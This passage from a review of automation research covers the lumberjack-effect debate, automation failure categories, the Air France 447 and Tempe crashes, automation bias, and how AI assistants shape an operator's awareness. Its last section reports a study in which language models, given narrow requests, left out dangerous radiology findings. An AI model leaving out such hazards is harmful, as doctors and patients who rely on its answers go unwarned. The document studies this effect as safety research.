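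Endsley suggested two further reasons for the missing effect: the operators had no competing tasks to distract them, and the display may have shown clearly what the automation was doing. She also argued that more automation makes a failure to recover more likely, not certain, so a few experiments in which operators recovered well don't disprove the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews did have competing tasks, since operators in a full-scope simulator have to handle several developing problems at once. They also objected that the lumberjack claim is supposed to hold everywhere, so its defenders can't defend it by adding conditions after the results are in.

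A claim that failure is more likely can still be tested if its supporters say beforehand how much more likely and in what circumstances. For example, if a clear display is thought to remove the effect, the same crews should show the effect with an opaque display but not with a clear one.

### What counts as an automation failure

Wickens and colleagues also argued that the automation in the Halden experiment never failed. The valve broke, but the procedure system stayed available and did not give wrong advice. We might expect a system that helps crews manage faults to help more as it becomes more automated, so finding no loss would not be surprising.

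Endsley accepted their other criticisms but rightly rejected this one. In the standard cases of lost awareness, the automation often works as designed. When one engine of the Boeing 747 over the Pacific lost power, the autopilot compensated correctly until it reached its limit. If the Halden experiment doesn't count because the fault was in the plant, the 747 case doesn't count either, because the fault was in the engine. In the Halden experiment, the procedure system could no longer continue, so the crew had to take over at least part of its work.

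Still, operators have a clue that something is wrong when a machine stops, but they may miss the fault if the machine keeps running. The Halden result is therefore better evidence about automation that stops than about automation that continues on false information.

In 2024, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by Skraaning and Jamieson, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), together with 15 commentaries. They argued that experimenters usually study a sudden, unexplained loss of an automatic function, which is too narrow, while counting every unexpected action by a machine as a failure would be too broad. They proposed three kinds of automation failure, which a controller's conflict detector can illustrate:

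- In an elementary failure, the detector itself breaks, for example because it loses power.
- In a systemic failure, the detector works but receives a false altitude from an aircraft, and so shows no conflict.
- In an interaction breakdown, the detector has entered a mode that ignores some of the traffic, and nothing on the screen tells the controller.

They put human and organisational mistakes, such as inadequate training, in a separate group. Endsley objected that these categories mix causes with effects. An operator who switches off automation by accident has made a slip, but poor design may have caused it. She thought the scheme also made it too easy to blame the operator. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* (2024), Cooke wanted to go further and study failures across a whole system of people and machines. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*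 (2024), van Paassen, Landman and colleagues proposed a complementary classification based on whether a task depends on practised skill, rules or deeper knowledge.

Skraaning and Jamieson answered that they wanted to help experimenters create realistic failures, not assign blame or explain accidents, and that a definition covering every bad outcome would be useless for that purpose. They reworded some categories to avoid blaming operators. They also agreed with Endsley that nobody had yet shown that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure, and said they were running experiments on systemic failures in nuclear plants.

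A 2025 experiment in simulated air traffic control gives some reason to expect such differences. The automation failed only once for each of the 192 participants, so nobody could learn to expect failures. Some people used a system that highlighted aircraft in conflict and left them to resolve it. Others used a more automated system that resolved the conflict. The share of people who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with the highlighting system, whereas the lumberjack effect would lead us to expect more trouble when the more automated system failed.

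The likely reason is that people relied on the highlighting to direct their attention, so they did not look at a conflict it missed. When people had both systems and only the one that resolved conflicts failed, they noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had that system alone. The failure's effect on the information on the screen seems to have mattered more than how much of the task the machine had been doing.

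The degree of automation is hard to define outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning went back to a 1998 Halden experiment in which process experts had classed six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. They tried to check the classification against records of how many automatic devices had operated and for how long, but they could justify almost any classification depending on how they did the calculation. Their paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) cites a similar experience among airlines. Several had defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots, but gave them up because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single scale.

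This limits what a designer can learn from the lumberjack claim. It doesn't undermine the Halden experiment, where the four versions of one procedure system could be put in order, or the 2014 analysis, which left out comparisons that had no clear order.

### How much depends on expertise

Jamieson and Skraaning argued that the 2014 analysis provides little evidence about complex work, because only four of its 18 experiments used participants other than students. They listed the results of those four, which seem to count against the lumberjack claim. The table shows what happened as the degree of automation rose.

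| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | Recovery after a failure | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing drones, 2009 | Military personnel without expertise in the task | Worse | Not scored | No difference |
| Supervising several drones, 2007 | Military personnel with some relevant expertise | No difference | Not scored | No difference |
| Detecting air traffic conflicts, 2005 | Air traffic controllers | No difference | No difference | No difference |
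| Flying a full airliner simulator, 2001 | Airline pilots | Better | Not scored | Not scored |

Most of the relevant cells in the table are empty or uninformative. Endsley notes that the 2009 experiment had six participants and the 2007 experiment had three in each condition. In both, performance tended to be worse with high automation in the circumstances where it was expected to be worse, but not significantly (p = 0.16 and p = 0.07). The 20 air traffic controllers also tended to do better without their conflict detector than with an unreliable one (p = 0.14). The ranking method counts all such trends as ties. They are weak evidence, and Endsley picked them out after seeing the results, but "no difference" in the table doesn't mean that anyone showed the difference to be negligible.

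The most important omission may be Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder's experiment with airline pilots. Onnasch and colleagues cite it as an example of automation helping in routine conditions and doing harm when it fails, but it has no score for recovery. This is probably because their 2014 analysis counted only cases in which the automation broke down completely and people went back to manual work, which would exclude pilots who follow bad advice from a machine that is still running. Jamieson and Skraaning later criticised this narrow definition of failure, but it had removed some of the best evidence against their own view.

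They also reclassified their own result. In the 2018 paper, they listed the Halden experiment's lack of an effect on performance under routine performance. By 2020 they were treating it as a result about performance after a failure and saying that they had no measure of routine performance. Wickens and colleagues therefore objected that the experiment could not show whether automation helped performance in normal operation and hurt it after a failure. The missing measure does prevent a test of the whole trade-off, but the experiment would still have shown a loss after a failure.

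Onnasch and colleagues reported that expertise made no difference to the pattern. But only one of their studies with experts measured recovery, so they had almost nothing to compare. Endsley pointed to aircraft accidents involving experienced crews. These suggest that training doesn't make people immune to the loss, but they don't show how often similar crews recovered or how the same crews would have done with less automation.

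Newer pooled results do not settle the question either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* found that, of seven factors associated with SA, task type had the strongest association. That fits Jamieson and Skraaning's warning against applying results from simple tasks to complex ones, but the analysis did not test whether SA falls as the degree of automation rises.

Even a clear difference between student experiments and the Halden experiment would not show that expertise was responsible, because the Halden operators also worked in crews, followed procedures, controlled a far more complicated plant and answered different questions about SA. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to test licensed operators and novices on the same simplified plant, with the same kinds of failure and the same measure of SA, at both low and high degrees of automation. If expertise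 protects against the loss of SA, the extra automation should reduce the licensed operators' SA less than the novices'.

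## Does "loss of situation awareness" explain accidents?

Accident reports offer another kind of evidence about experts. Investigators can often establish, second by second, what the instruments displayed, what the operators said and even where they were looking, in an emergency that no laboratory could stage. But investigators also know the outcome, which can tempt them to work backwards from it and conclude that somebody had lost situation awareness (SA).

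The label "loss of situation awareness" covers very different failures. The pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, were trying hard to understand what was happening and never did. The woman supervising a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was looking at her phone.

### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, the captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 UTC, leaving two copilots. The copilot in the right seat, who had 2,936 flying hours, was flying the aircraft, while the one in the left seat, who had 6,547, was monitoring.

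Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became wrong and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft crashed 4 minutes and 23 seconds after that.

| Time (UTC) | What the aircraft was doing | What the pilots could see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Level at 35,000 feet; the autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust | An alarm for the disconnection; wrong speeds within seconds; a brief stall warning |
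| 2:10:16 | Climbing, with the nose rising towards 11 degrees | Wrong speeds and a growing list of failure messages |
| 2:10:36 | Near 37,000 feet, still climbing | The left display gives a correct speed again, 223 knots |
| 2:10:51 | Approaching a stall; the flying pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose | A continuous stall warning, then shaking |
| About 2:11:06 | Near the top of the climb, at about 38,000 feet | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots |
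| About 2:11:45 | Falling through 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet a minute | The captain has just returned; the speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops |
| About 2:12:17 | The flying pilot lowers the nose | The speeds return and the stall warning sounds again |
| 2:14:28 | Hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up | Ground proximity warnings for the last 11 seconds |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, a pilot has to lower the nose. The pilot at the controls mostly raised it, and the wings' angle to the air passed 40 degrees.

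The pilots noticed a good deal. Within 11 seconds, the monitoring pilot said they had lost the speeds. He then noticed the climb and asked the flying pilot several times to descend. But nobody mentioned the stall, although a synthetic voice called out "stall" continuously for 54 seconds.

The BEA could not rule out that the pilots did not notice the stall warning. An alert for straying from the set altitude had already sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the warning, and people busy with a difficult visual task can miss sounds. The pilots may instead have heard the warning and not believed it, and the flying pilot's actions fit this better. He set full thrust when the warning began, which pilots were then taught to do when approaching a stall. But 51 seconds after it began he said, "I have the impression we have speed", cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, as if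 the aircraft were going too fast.

Several things could have suggested excessive speed. The airflow was noisy, and shaking can come from flying too fast as well as from a stall. A failure message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. Around the start of the long warning, an arrow on the speed display probably indicated acceleration. The flight director, a pair of bars that show where to point the nose, had reappeared and was indicating a climb. The flying pilot may also have believed that an Airbus could not stall, which is roughly true when its normal flight-control protections are working, but these had switched off when the speed readings went wrong.

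In terms of the data/frame model, he seems to have had two frames, too fast and too slow, and acted on both without testing either. The instruments showed evidence that would have distinguished them. A nose well above the horizon, engines near full power and a descent of 10,000 feet a minute fit a stall and little else. But the stall warning was now misleading. It stopped when the aircraft was deeply stalled, because the measurements it relied on had become invalid, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

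The captain saw the instrument readings at this point but had not seen what led to them. The copilots told him that they had lost control and tried everything. He did not work out the rest of the situation, which the BEA thought would have been very difficult for him to do.

The main failure was therefore one of sense-making (Level 2 SA), though the pilots may also have failed to perceive the warning. These failures need different remedies. A more noticeable warning could help a pilot who has not heard the first one, but a pilot who thinks the warning is false needs a reason to believe it.

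The BEA also asked whether a different crew would have done the same. Air France pilots had reported nine incidents of unreliable speeds in cruise between May 2008 and March 2009, and the stall warning had sounded in seven of them. In the earlier incidents that the investigators studied, almost every crew that heard the warning found it surprising and irrelevant, and apparently none carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speeds. The pilots of flight 447 had practised that manoeuvre only in a simulated climb after takeoff, where they expected the fault and saw no failure messages.

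So it was fairly normal to distrust the warning. The flying pilot's first pull on the controls is also easy to understand as a startled reaction, but the investigators could only suggest possible reasons why he kept raising the nose. Pilots had confused flying too slowly with flying too fast before. In 1974, the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 with iced-up probes mistook a stall warning for the shaking that comes with excessive speed, tried to slow down, and crashed.

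### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a stretch of road four lanes wide, away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), combines the car's data with video of the operator.

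| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
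| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second delay before any braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still delaying | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

The software discarded an object's earlier positions every time it changed the classification. After each change, it therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement, and it usually predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms, and they relied on the operator to respond to real hazards.

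The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards where she had put the phone, and looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no interaction.

The operator could have seen the pedestrian. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car slowly towards the site could make out a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. On the night of the crash, the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the collision point and travelling at nearly 45 mph. Police calculated a braking rate for that road at which the car needed about 73 feet to stop. That left 170 feet, or about 2.6 seconds, to notice the pedestrian and start braking. The NTSB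 made a more cautious estimate of 1.9 seconds from that point, or 3.5 seconds for a driver who saw the pedestrian as soon as the radar detected her.

This was a failure of perception. Nothing suggests that the operator had seen the pedestrian and misunderstood what she was doing. When the operator did look up, it was too late, but she began steering in about a second, so the situation was easy to understand by then.

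That doesn't explain why she wasn't looking. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's management of risk. About five months earlier, the company had gone from two people in each car to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the video. It had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, the automatic braking avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

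### Dekker's objection

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has flown the Boeing 737, has argued for years that "loss of situation awareness" explains nothing. His 2016 editorial in *HindSight* magazine is about Nathan Poloski, a US Navy pilot who died in 2014 when two fighters collided over the Pacific. A vice admiral said Poloski should have had more situational awareness, which here meant looking outside instead of relying only on the instruments. According to Dekker, the Navy never recovered either aircraft or released their maintenance records.

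Dekker argues that the phrase only describes the difference between what investigators know now and what the pilot knew then. After a collision, it is obvious that the pilot should have been looking at the other aircraft, but beforehand it was one of many things that might have deserved attention. Calling this difference a "loss" treats it as a failing in the pilot, so the organisation no longer has to ask harder questions about itself. Dekker likes to quote Charles Billings, who told an early conference on situation awareness that it is a construct, an abstraction devised by researchers, and that "constructs can't cause anything".

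The phrase has also been used in legal proceedings. Dekker describes a Canadian criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and was therefore criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. A coroner found that the crew of an American jet had lost situational awareness when they bombed the wrong village in Afghanistan in 2007, killing three British soldiers.

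Dekker wants investigators to start from the gap between the information available and what the operator noticed, then reconstruct what the operator was trying to do and why it made sense to look where he or she looked. Dekker expects that investigators will then find they don't need the term "loss of situation awareness". The two official reports give this some support, since neither agency's summary of the causes uses the term.

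Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) criticize the field more broadly in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They argue that it treats people as unreliable components and tries to control them with training and procedures written for work as somebody imagined it, which always differs from actual work. Uber's procedures, for example, required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake while watching a car that usually drove itself without trouble. Despite checking so little video, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

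Dekker is right that the label "loss of situation awareness" can end an investigation too early. But its definition conflates two gaps. The first is between what people know after an accident and what anyone could have known before it. The second, which Dekker accepts is real, is between the information available at the time and what the operator took in. In Tempe, anyone in the car could have said before the pedestrian appeared that someone responsible for a car at 45 mph should be watching the road, so that judgment does not depend on hindsight.

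### Circular explanations

John Flach, another human factors researcher, raised the problem of circularity in 1995. Someone might say that a pilot lost SA because of complacency and, when asked how they know the pilot was complacent, reply that the pilot lost SA. Each term is then the only evidence for the other. Carsten and Vanderhaegen recount that Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made the same complaint in 2004 and called such explanations "folk models", meaning common-sense stories in scientific language.

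The Tempe investigation comes close to this circular reasoning. The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This fairly describes how she supervised the car, and it does not depend on the crash. The camera recorded how often she looked at the road, and the system was experimental and had returned control to her about 19 minutes earlier.

Complacency is a weaker explanation. The evidence that it caused the distraction comes from research on other people. This operator had driven the route 73 times, so she may well have come to trust the car. But her show was already playing when the car reached the public road, so her attention did not simply drift during the drive. She could have been bored, or confident that nobody would review the video, and calling her complacent doesn't help us choose between these explanations.

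Flach is also concerned about how researchers picture awareness. In *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015), a commentary on Endsley's work, Flach contrasts two views. One treats the mind and the situation as separate systems, with awareness as a copy of the world inside the head. The other treats them as a single system in which each shapes the other.

The second view suits flight 447, because the pilots' own actions were creating the situation they had to understand. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was flying level and normally, and only its speed readings were wrong. The flying pilot's response caused the stall, and his later actions changed what the instruments displayed and when the warning sounded. Saying that he lost track of the situation leaves out how much of it he had created. Investigators can still ask what he knew at a given moment, and Endsley's theory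 allows that people's actions change what they need to know.

### Awareness spread across a system

Stanton and colleagues, who attribute SA to the whole system, begin their account of flight 447 with the cockpit systems, which lacked the current airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not know why, what flight data had led to the disconnection, or which control inputs would have corrected the situation.

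In a 2015 exchange, Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton accepted much of Dekker's case against blaming individuals. They argued that situation awareness is a valuable concept when researchers use it to study how a whole system works, including all its operators and the relevant equipment.

This approach does find things that a study of the pilots' minds could miss. The A330's computers had switched off the normal flight protections because of a check designed to catch events such as several probes icing over at once. The computers had therefore detected something close to the actual problem, but the pilots got no message that their speed readings were unreliable. In Tempe, the car's software had tracked the pedestrian for 4.4 seconds before it predicted a collision, and it alerted the operator a second after that. An investigator who asks where each piece of information was and why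 it went no further quickly finds faults that a designer can fix.

The benefit of calling this awareness is less clear. "The probes gave wrong readings" is plainer than "the aeroplane was not aware of its speed", and it doesn't suggest that a probe understands anything. Applying the concept to the system doesn't remove the circularity either. If every accident is taken to show that the system lost SA, the phrase restates the outcome, just as it did when investigators applied it to pilots.

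### Endsley's answers

Endsley answers the charge of circularity by arguing that researchers can measure SA before anyone knows the outcome, as they do when they freeze a simulation to ask participants questions.

This is a good answer. The weak link between SA and performance is awkward for the theory, but it strengthens this answer, because if an SA score were only another name for the outcome, the two would match almost perfectly.

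But the answer supports measuring SA in experiments, which doesn't justify applying the label to an accident where nobody measured it. Researchers can pause a simulation to question pilots about what they know. Nobody could do that on flight 447, so investigators have to find other evidence of what its pilots knew.

Endsley answers the systems view by arguing that information held elsewhere in a system does not help the person who needs it. Both accidents support this. The pilots could not use a diagnosis that stayed inside the flight-control computers, and the operator in Tempe could not use a radar track.

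But the reply applies only when a person has to act on the information. If Volvo's automatic braking had been on, the car could probably have avoided the pedestrian even while the operator was looking at her phone. The operator's awareness mattered because Uber had made her the last safeguard. The two approaches can therefore complement each other. A study of the whole system can establish who or what needs a piece of information, and Endsley's approach can then establish whether a person who needed it had it.

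Endsley also denies that the concept blames the operator. According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen, she defends it as a way to diagnose how to improve a system's design. It can serve that purpose, since knowing that the pilots lacked an explanation for the disconnection points directly to the missing message. But Dekker's court cases show that people can also use the concept to assign blame, and Endsley can't prevent that by pointing out that the definition doesn't require blame.

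### When the phrase is a finding

One way to judge a claim of lost SA is to ask what evidence would have counted against it, such as a finding that the operator knew the relevant fact and crashed anyway. The claim is informative if an investigator could have found such evidence, but otherwise it only restates the accident.

Investigators could use video to test the claim that the Tempe operator did not see the pedestrian in time. The video showed her looking down. If it had shown her watching the road, they would have had to look for another explanation, such as poor lighting or slow reactions. She had also looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same section of road about 23 minutes earlier, on her first lap, without crashing. Her awareness of the road was just as poor then, so investigators can establish the lapse without relying on the crash. The first lap also shows that the lapse was not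 enough to cause an accident by itself.

For flight 447, "the crew lost situation awareness" is too vague to test. It has to be broken into separate claims.

| Claim | Evidence apart from the crash | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The pilots did not know their airspeed at first | The recorded speeds were wrong | True, but the displays gave them no reliable speed to read |
| They never noticed that they were climbing | The monitoring pilot said so and asked for a descent | False |
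| The flying pilot did not understand that the aircraft was stalled | He spoke of having speed, cut the thrust and tried the speedbrakes | Well supported |
| The pilots did not hear the stall warning | They never mentioned it, but the flying pilot set full thrust as it began | Undecided |

The third claim is a real finding because the cockpit recording could have contradicted it, by showing a correct diagnosis followed by a failed recovery. But it explains the accident only when combined with the misleading cues, the training and the earlier pull on the controls that made the wrong diagnosis possible.

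Poloski's case, as Dekker tells it, fails the test. The claim that he relied on his instruments and did not look outside is specific enough. But without the aircraft, the pilot or a record of where he looked, the main evidence for it seems to be that the jets collided. He might have looked but been unable to see the other fighter, or seen it but been unable to turn.

Courts also need the details because negligence concerns what people do or fail to do, and not knowing something is not in itself an act. The Tempe operator chose to have a show playing while she was responsible for a car, and a court can judge that choice without the concept of SA. The pilots of flight 447 misread the emergency while attending to it. Saying that the operator and the pilots both "lost situation awareness" leaves out the difference that matters most for deciding whether anyone deserves punishment.

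The same caution applies to the accident counts that helped make SA a research priority, including Endsley's review of airline accidents. Some of those cases would no doubt pass the test, because cockpit recordings often show what a crew believed. Until someone separates those cases from the rest, we can learn little from the counts about how often better awareness would have prevented a crash.

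## What happens when an AI system watches and interprets for the operator?

In Tempe, the car's software detected the pedestrian several seconds before it alerted the operator. An AI system that passes on such information sooner could save lives. Many AI systems filter, alert, summarise, diagnose or recommend, while a person still decides. European aviation regulators put these systems in the lowest class of their AI scale, "assistance to human" (scale reproduced in Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective*).

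Advice from an AI system can add to what an operator knows, but it also changes where they look and which questions they ask. Even an operator who is free to ignore the advice may therefore miss things they would have noticed without it.

### Effects on each level of awareness

A filter or an alert mainly affects perception (Level 1 SA). It can help an air traffic controller notice an aircraft they would have missed, but it also makes anything it doesn't mark easier to overlook. The second effect probably occurred in the air traffic control experiment with the system that highlighted conflicts.

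When an AI system provides a diagnosis, it supplies comprehension (Level 2), which makes the operator's own understanding harder to measure. If an experimenter freezes the simulation and asks which two aircraft are in conflict, the controller can repeat what the conflict detector displayed. The controller does know the correct answer, but would have answered incorrectly if the detector had been wrong. To find out how much operators understand for themselves, researchers have to include trials in which the system is wrong, or ask operators what evidence supports the diagnosis.

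Computers can often help most with projection (Level 3), because they can calculate a closest approach faster and more accurately than a person. But an operator can mistake a forecast for a fact when it is drawn as a single line on a map.

Advice can also save operators time, which they can use to keep track of everything else. This seems to have happened in Endsley and Kaber's experiment with moving boxes. Whether an operator gains or loses overall depends on how they use that time and whether the advice is right.

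### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice, or its lack of warning, instead of examining the evidence. It can lead to errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which the operator acts on wrong advice.

A conflict detector might extend every aircraft's track in a straight line. If one aircraft is cleared for a turn that will take it into the path of another, the detector shows no conflict. A controller who relies on it and does nothing, although the clearance is on record, makes an error of omission. The detector may also warn of a conflict between two aircraft when one of them is about to turn away anyway. If the controller trusts the warning and sends that aircraft the other way, towards a third, that is an error of commission.

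Automation bias overlaps with complacency, since an operator who checks too rarely tends to make errors of omission. But an operator can check constantly and still follow bad advice, because the advice affects how they interpret what they find.

An operator can follow wrong advice without being biased. Suppose a system's recommendations are right 95 times in 100, and a controller working alone is right 85 times. A controller who always follows the system makes 5 mistakes instead of 15. If a 20-second check would catch three of those five, a controller who skips it may be biased, or may have needed the 20 seconds for something more urgent. Researchers therefore have to show that the operator could have found the contrary evidence with reasonable time and effort. Otherwise, "automation bias" can be criticized, like "loss of situation awareness", for only renaming the mistake.

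### Thirty pilots and an early suggestion

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, recorded what experts examined as well as what they decided. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, used a planning computer to reroute four flights around storms, thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers randomly gave each pilot one of three versions of the computer, with ten pilots per version:

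- With the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking on waypoints, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- With the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had the same tools, but it also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case, one that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

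All the pilots had the same weather data. The table shows how many pilots out of ten did each thing in the first three cases.

| Case | What the pilots did | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Chose the route the computer favoured | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 8 | 5 | 4 |
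| 2 | Chose the more efficient side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Worked out more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | Chose a poor route that the computer favoured | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the first case, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, and every route was acceptable. The ten pilots who sketched their routes had to pick the next waypoint near the edge of the storm, so they zoomed in. They saw how close the shortest leg ran to the forecast storm, and some wondered aloud what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Six of them stayed farther from the storm. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at it on a map of the whole country and decided it was fine.

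The researchers had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not foresee that the first case would show this effect. They admit they had made the same oversight as the pilots who used the automatic version.

The second case favoured the computer. Flying south of the storm meant headwinds, so it used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, and three of the ten never opened the wind display. Only three pilots with the on-request version opened it, but nine chose the better side because the computer's calculations included the wind. Their decisions were good even though most of them had not looked at an important Level 1 fact, and their routes alone would not have revealed this.

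In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain. It automatically suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have grown together. Four of the ten pilots who saw this suggestion at the start chose the route, compared with one of the pilots who had only the sketching tool.

This best-known result is weaker than it sounds. With ten pilots in each group, a gap of at least three between these two groups would occur by chance about 30% of the time, and Layton and colleagues report no significance test for it. They have better evidence that the versions changed how pilots explored the alternatives, since the differences in the first and third cases were statistically significant.

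In the third case, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out other kinds of route, which also doesn't fit the usual picture of people blindly obeying a machine. Several drew a western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast on its last part, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then returned to the computer's eastern route without examining its weather as closely. One later said he would have preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

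Layton and colleagues therefore think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. A designer who accepted this explanation might simply force people to consider an alternative, which these pilots had already done. The pilots lacked a reason to apply the same standard to both routes, and the suggestion had become the default that the alternative had to beat.

Planning by hand didn't guarantee a good route either. The pilot who sketched the poor eastern route chose one waypoint at a time and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. Another pilot who sketched a route went so far around the storms that the flight used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route.

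The fourth case had fewer plausible routes, and the version of the computer made no clear difference. All the pilots worked through the cases in the same order, so those with the automatic version had already seen two good suggestions when the bad one appeared. The experiment can't show whether they would have accepted the bad suggestion without seeing the good ones first.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers (*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*). In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith et al. (1997) conclude from both groups that an early suggestion influences how people assess the situation, before they compare any plans.

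### Receiving a finished frame

In the data/frame model, people form a frame, or initial explanation of a situation, from a few cues they notice. When an AI system supplies its interpretation therefore matters. If it supplies a frame before the operator has formed one, it has already selected the cues that the operator would otherwise have picked out.

In the earlier example, a water tank was draining because a supply valve had drifted partly closed. An AI assistant that reads every message in the control room might display a summary stating that the outlet pipe is probably leaking, that the level will reach the shutdown point in 14 minutes, and that someone should isolate the pipe. The assistant would have forecast the level correctly but misidentified the cause.

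An operator working without the assistant may also suspect a leak. But to confirm it, they have to compare the water entering the tank with the water leaving, and they may then notice that the inflow has dropped. The operator with the summary has no particular reason to make that comparison. If someone then reports that the floor under the pipe is dry, and the assistant leaves the report out as unimportant, the operator also misses a surprise that might have made them question the diagnosis.

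People also fixate on their own explanations, as the trainee anaesthetists did, but the trainees kept seeing their patient's oxygen fall, which was evidence that the treatment was not working. When the same system both explains the situation and selects the evidence, a single mistake can affect both, so the operator sees evidence that fits the mistaken explanation.

The same ability could help an operator who is stuck. None of the officers in Kosovo suspected that the students' mothers were keeping them at home, but an assistant might well have listed that among the possible reasons for an empty bus. Somebody would still have to test the possibilities, though, which the "vagabonding" trainees failed to do.

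### When the model leaves out the danger

An AI assistant can mislead an operator by leaving something out, even when everything it says is correct. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether AI models fail to mention a serious danger when someone asks them about something else. The study did not test operators.

The idea comes from experiments on people. Shin cites one in which 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for small growths failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added. In another, 11 of 12 eye specialists missed signs of iron poisoning when asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

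For the main test, Shin wrote 64 radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding, such as air trapped in the chest under pressure. Four models received each case with three different instructions: to report all significant findings, to work up the nodule in detail, and to report only on the nodule.

The models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when asked to report everything, but much less often when asked only for a work-up of the nodule. With the narrower request, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Shin calls the difference in mention rates between the two instructions the inattentional gap, which was 92 percentage points for GPT-4o. The models still completed the requested work-up in 91% of cases overall.

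Under the third instruction, the models reported no other findings. This is the least surprising result, because the instruction told them not to. The instruction to work up the nodule is more worrying because a busy doctor could easily write it without meaning for the models to leave out a collapsed lung.

More capable models were not reliably safer. On a smaller set of 24 cases, GPT-5 left out the danger in every usable answer to both narrow instructions, although only nine such answers to the work-up request could be compared with the open version. Gemini 2.5 Pro left it out almost every time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, even though the request was equally narrow. An operator could not have guessed this difference from the quality of the models' prose. Shin ran these tests in June 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

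Besides lacking operators, the experiment used artificial cases and relied on language models to judge the answers, though the judges agreed closely with each other. The gap was also smaller in a set of driving scenarios, where the hazards were more striking.

How much an AI summary helps an operator catch hazards depends on whether the operator also reads the original data. Suppose the summary leaves out 10% of hazards and an operator reading the original data would also miss 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1% of hazards. But if the operator reads only the summary, at least 10% are missed, which is no better than the operator would have done alone. Even if the operator reads both, the mistakes may not be independent, because hazards that are easy for a model to miss may also be easy for a person to miss.

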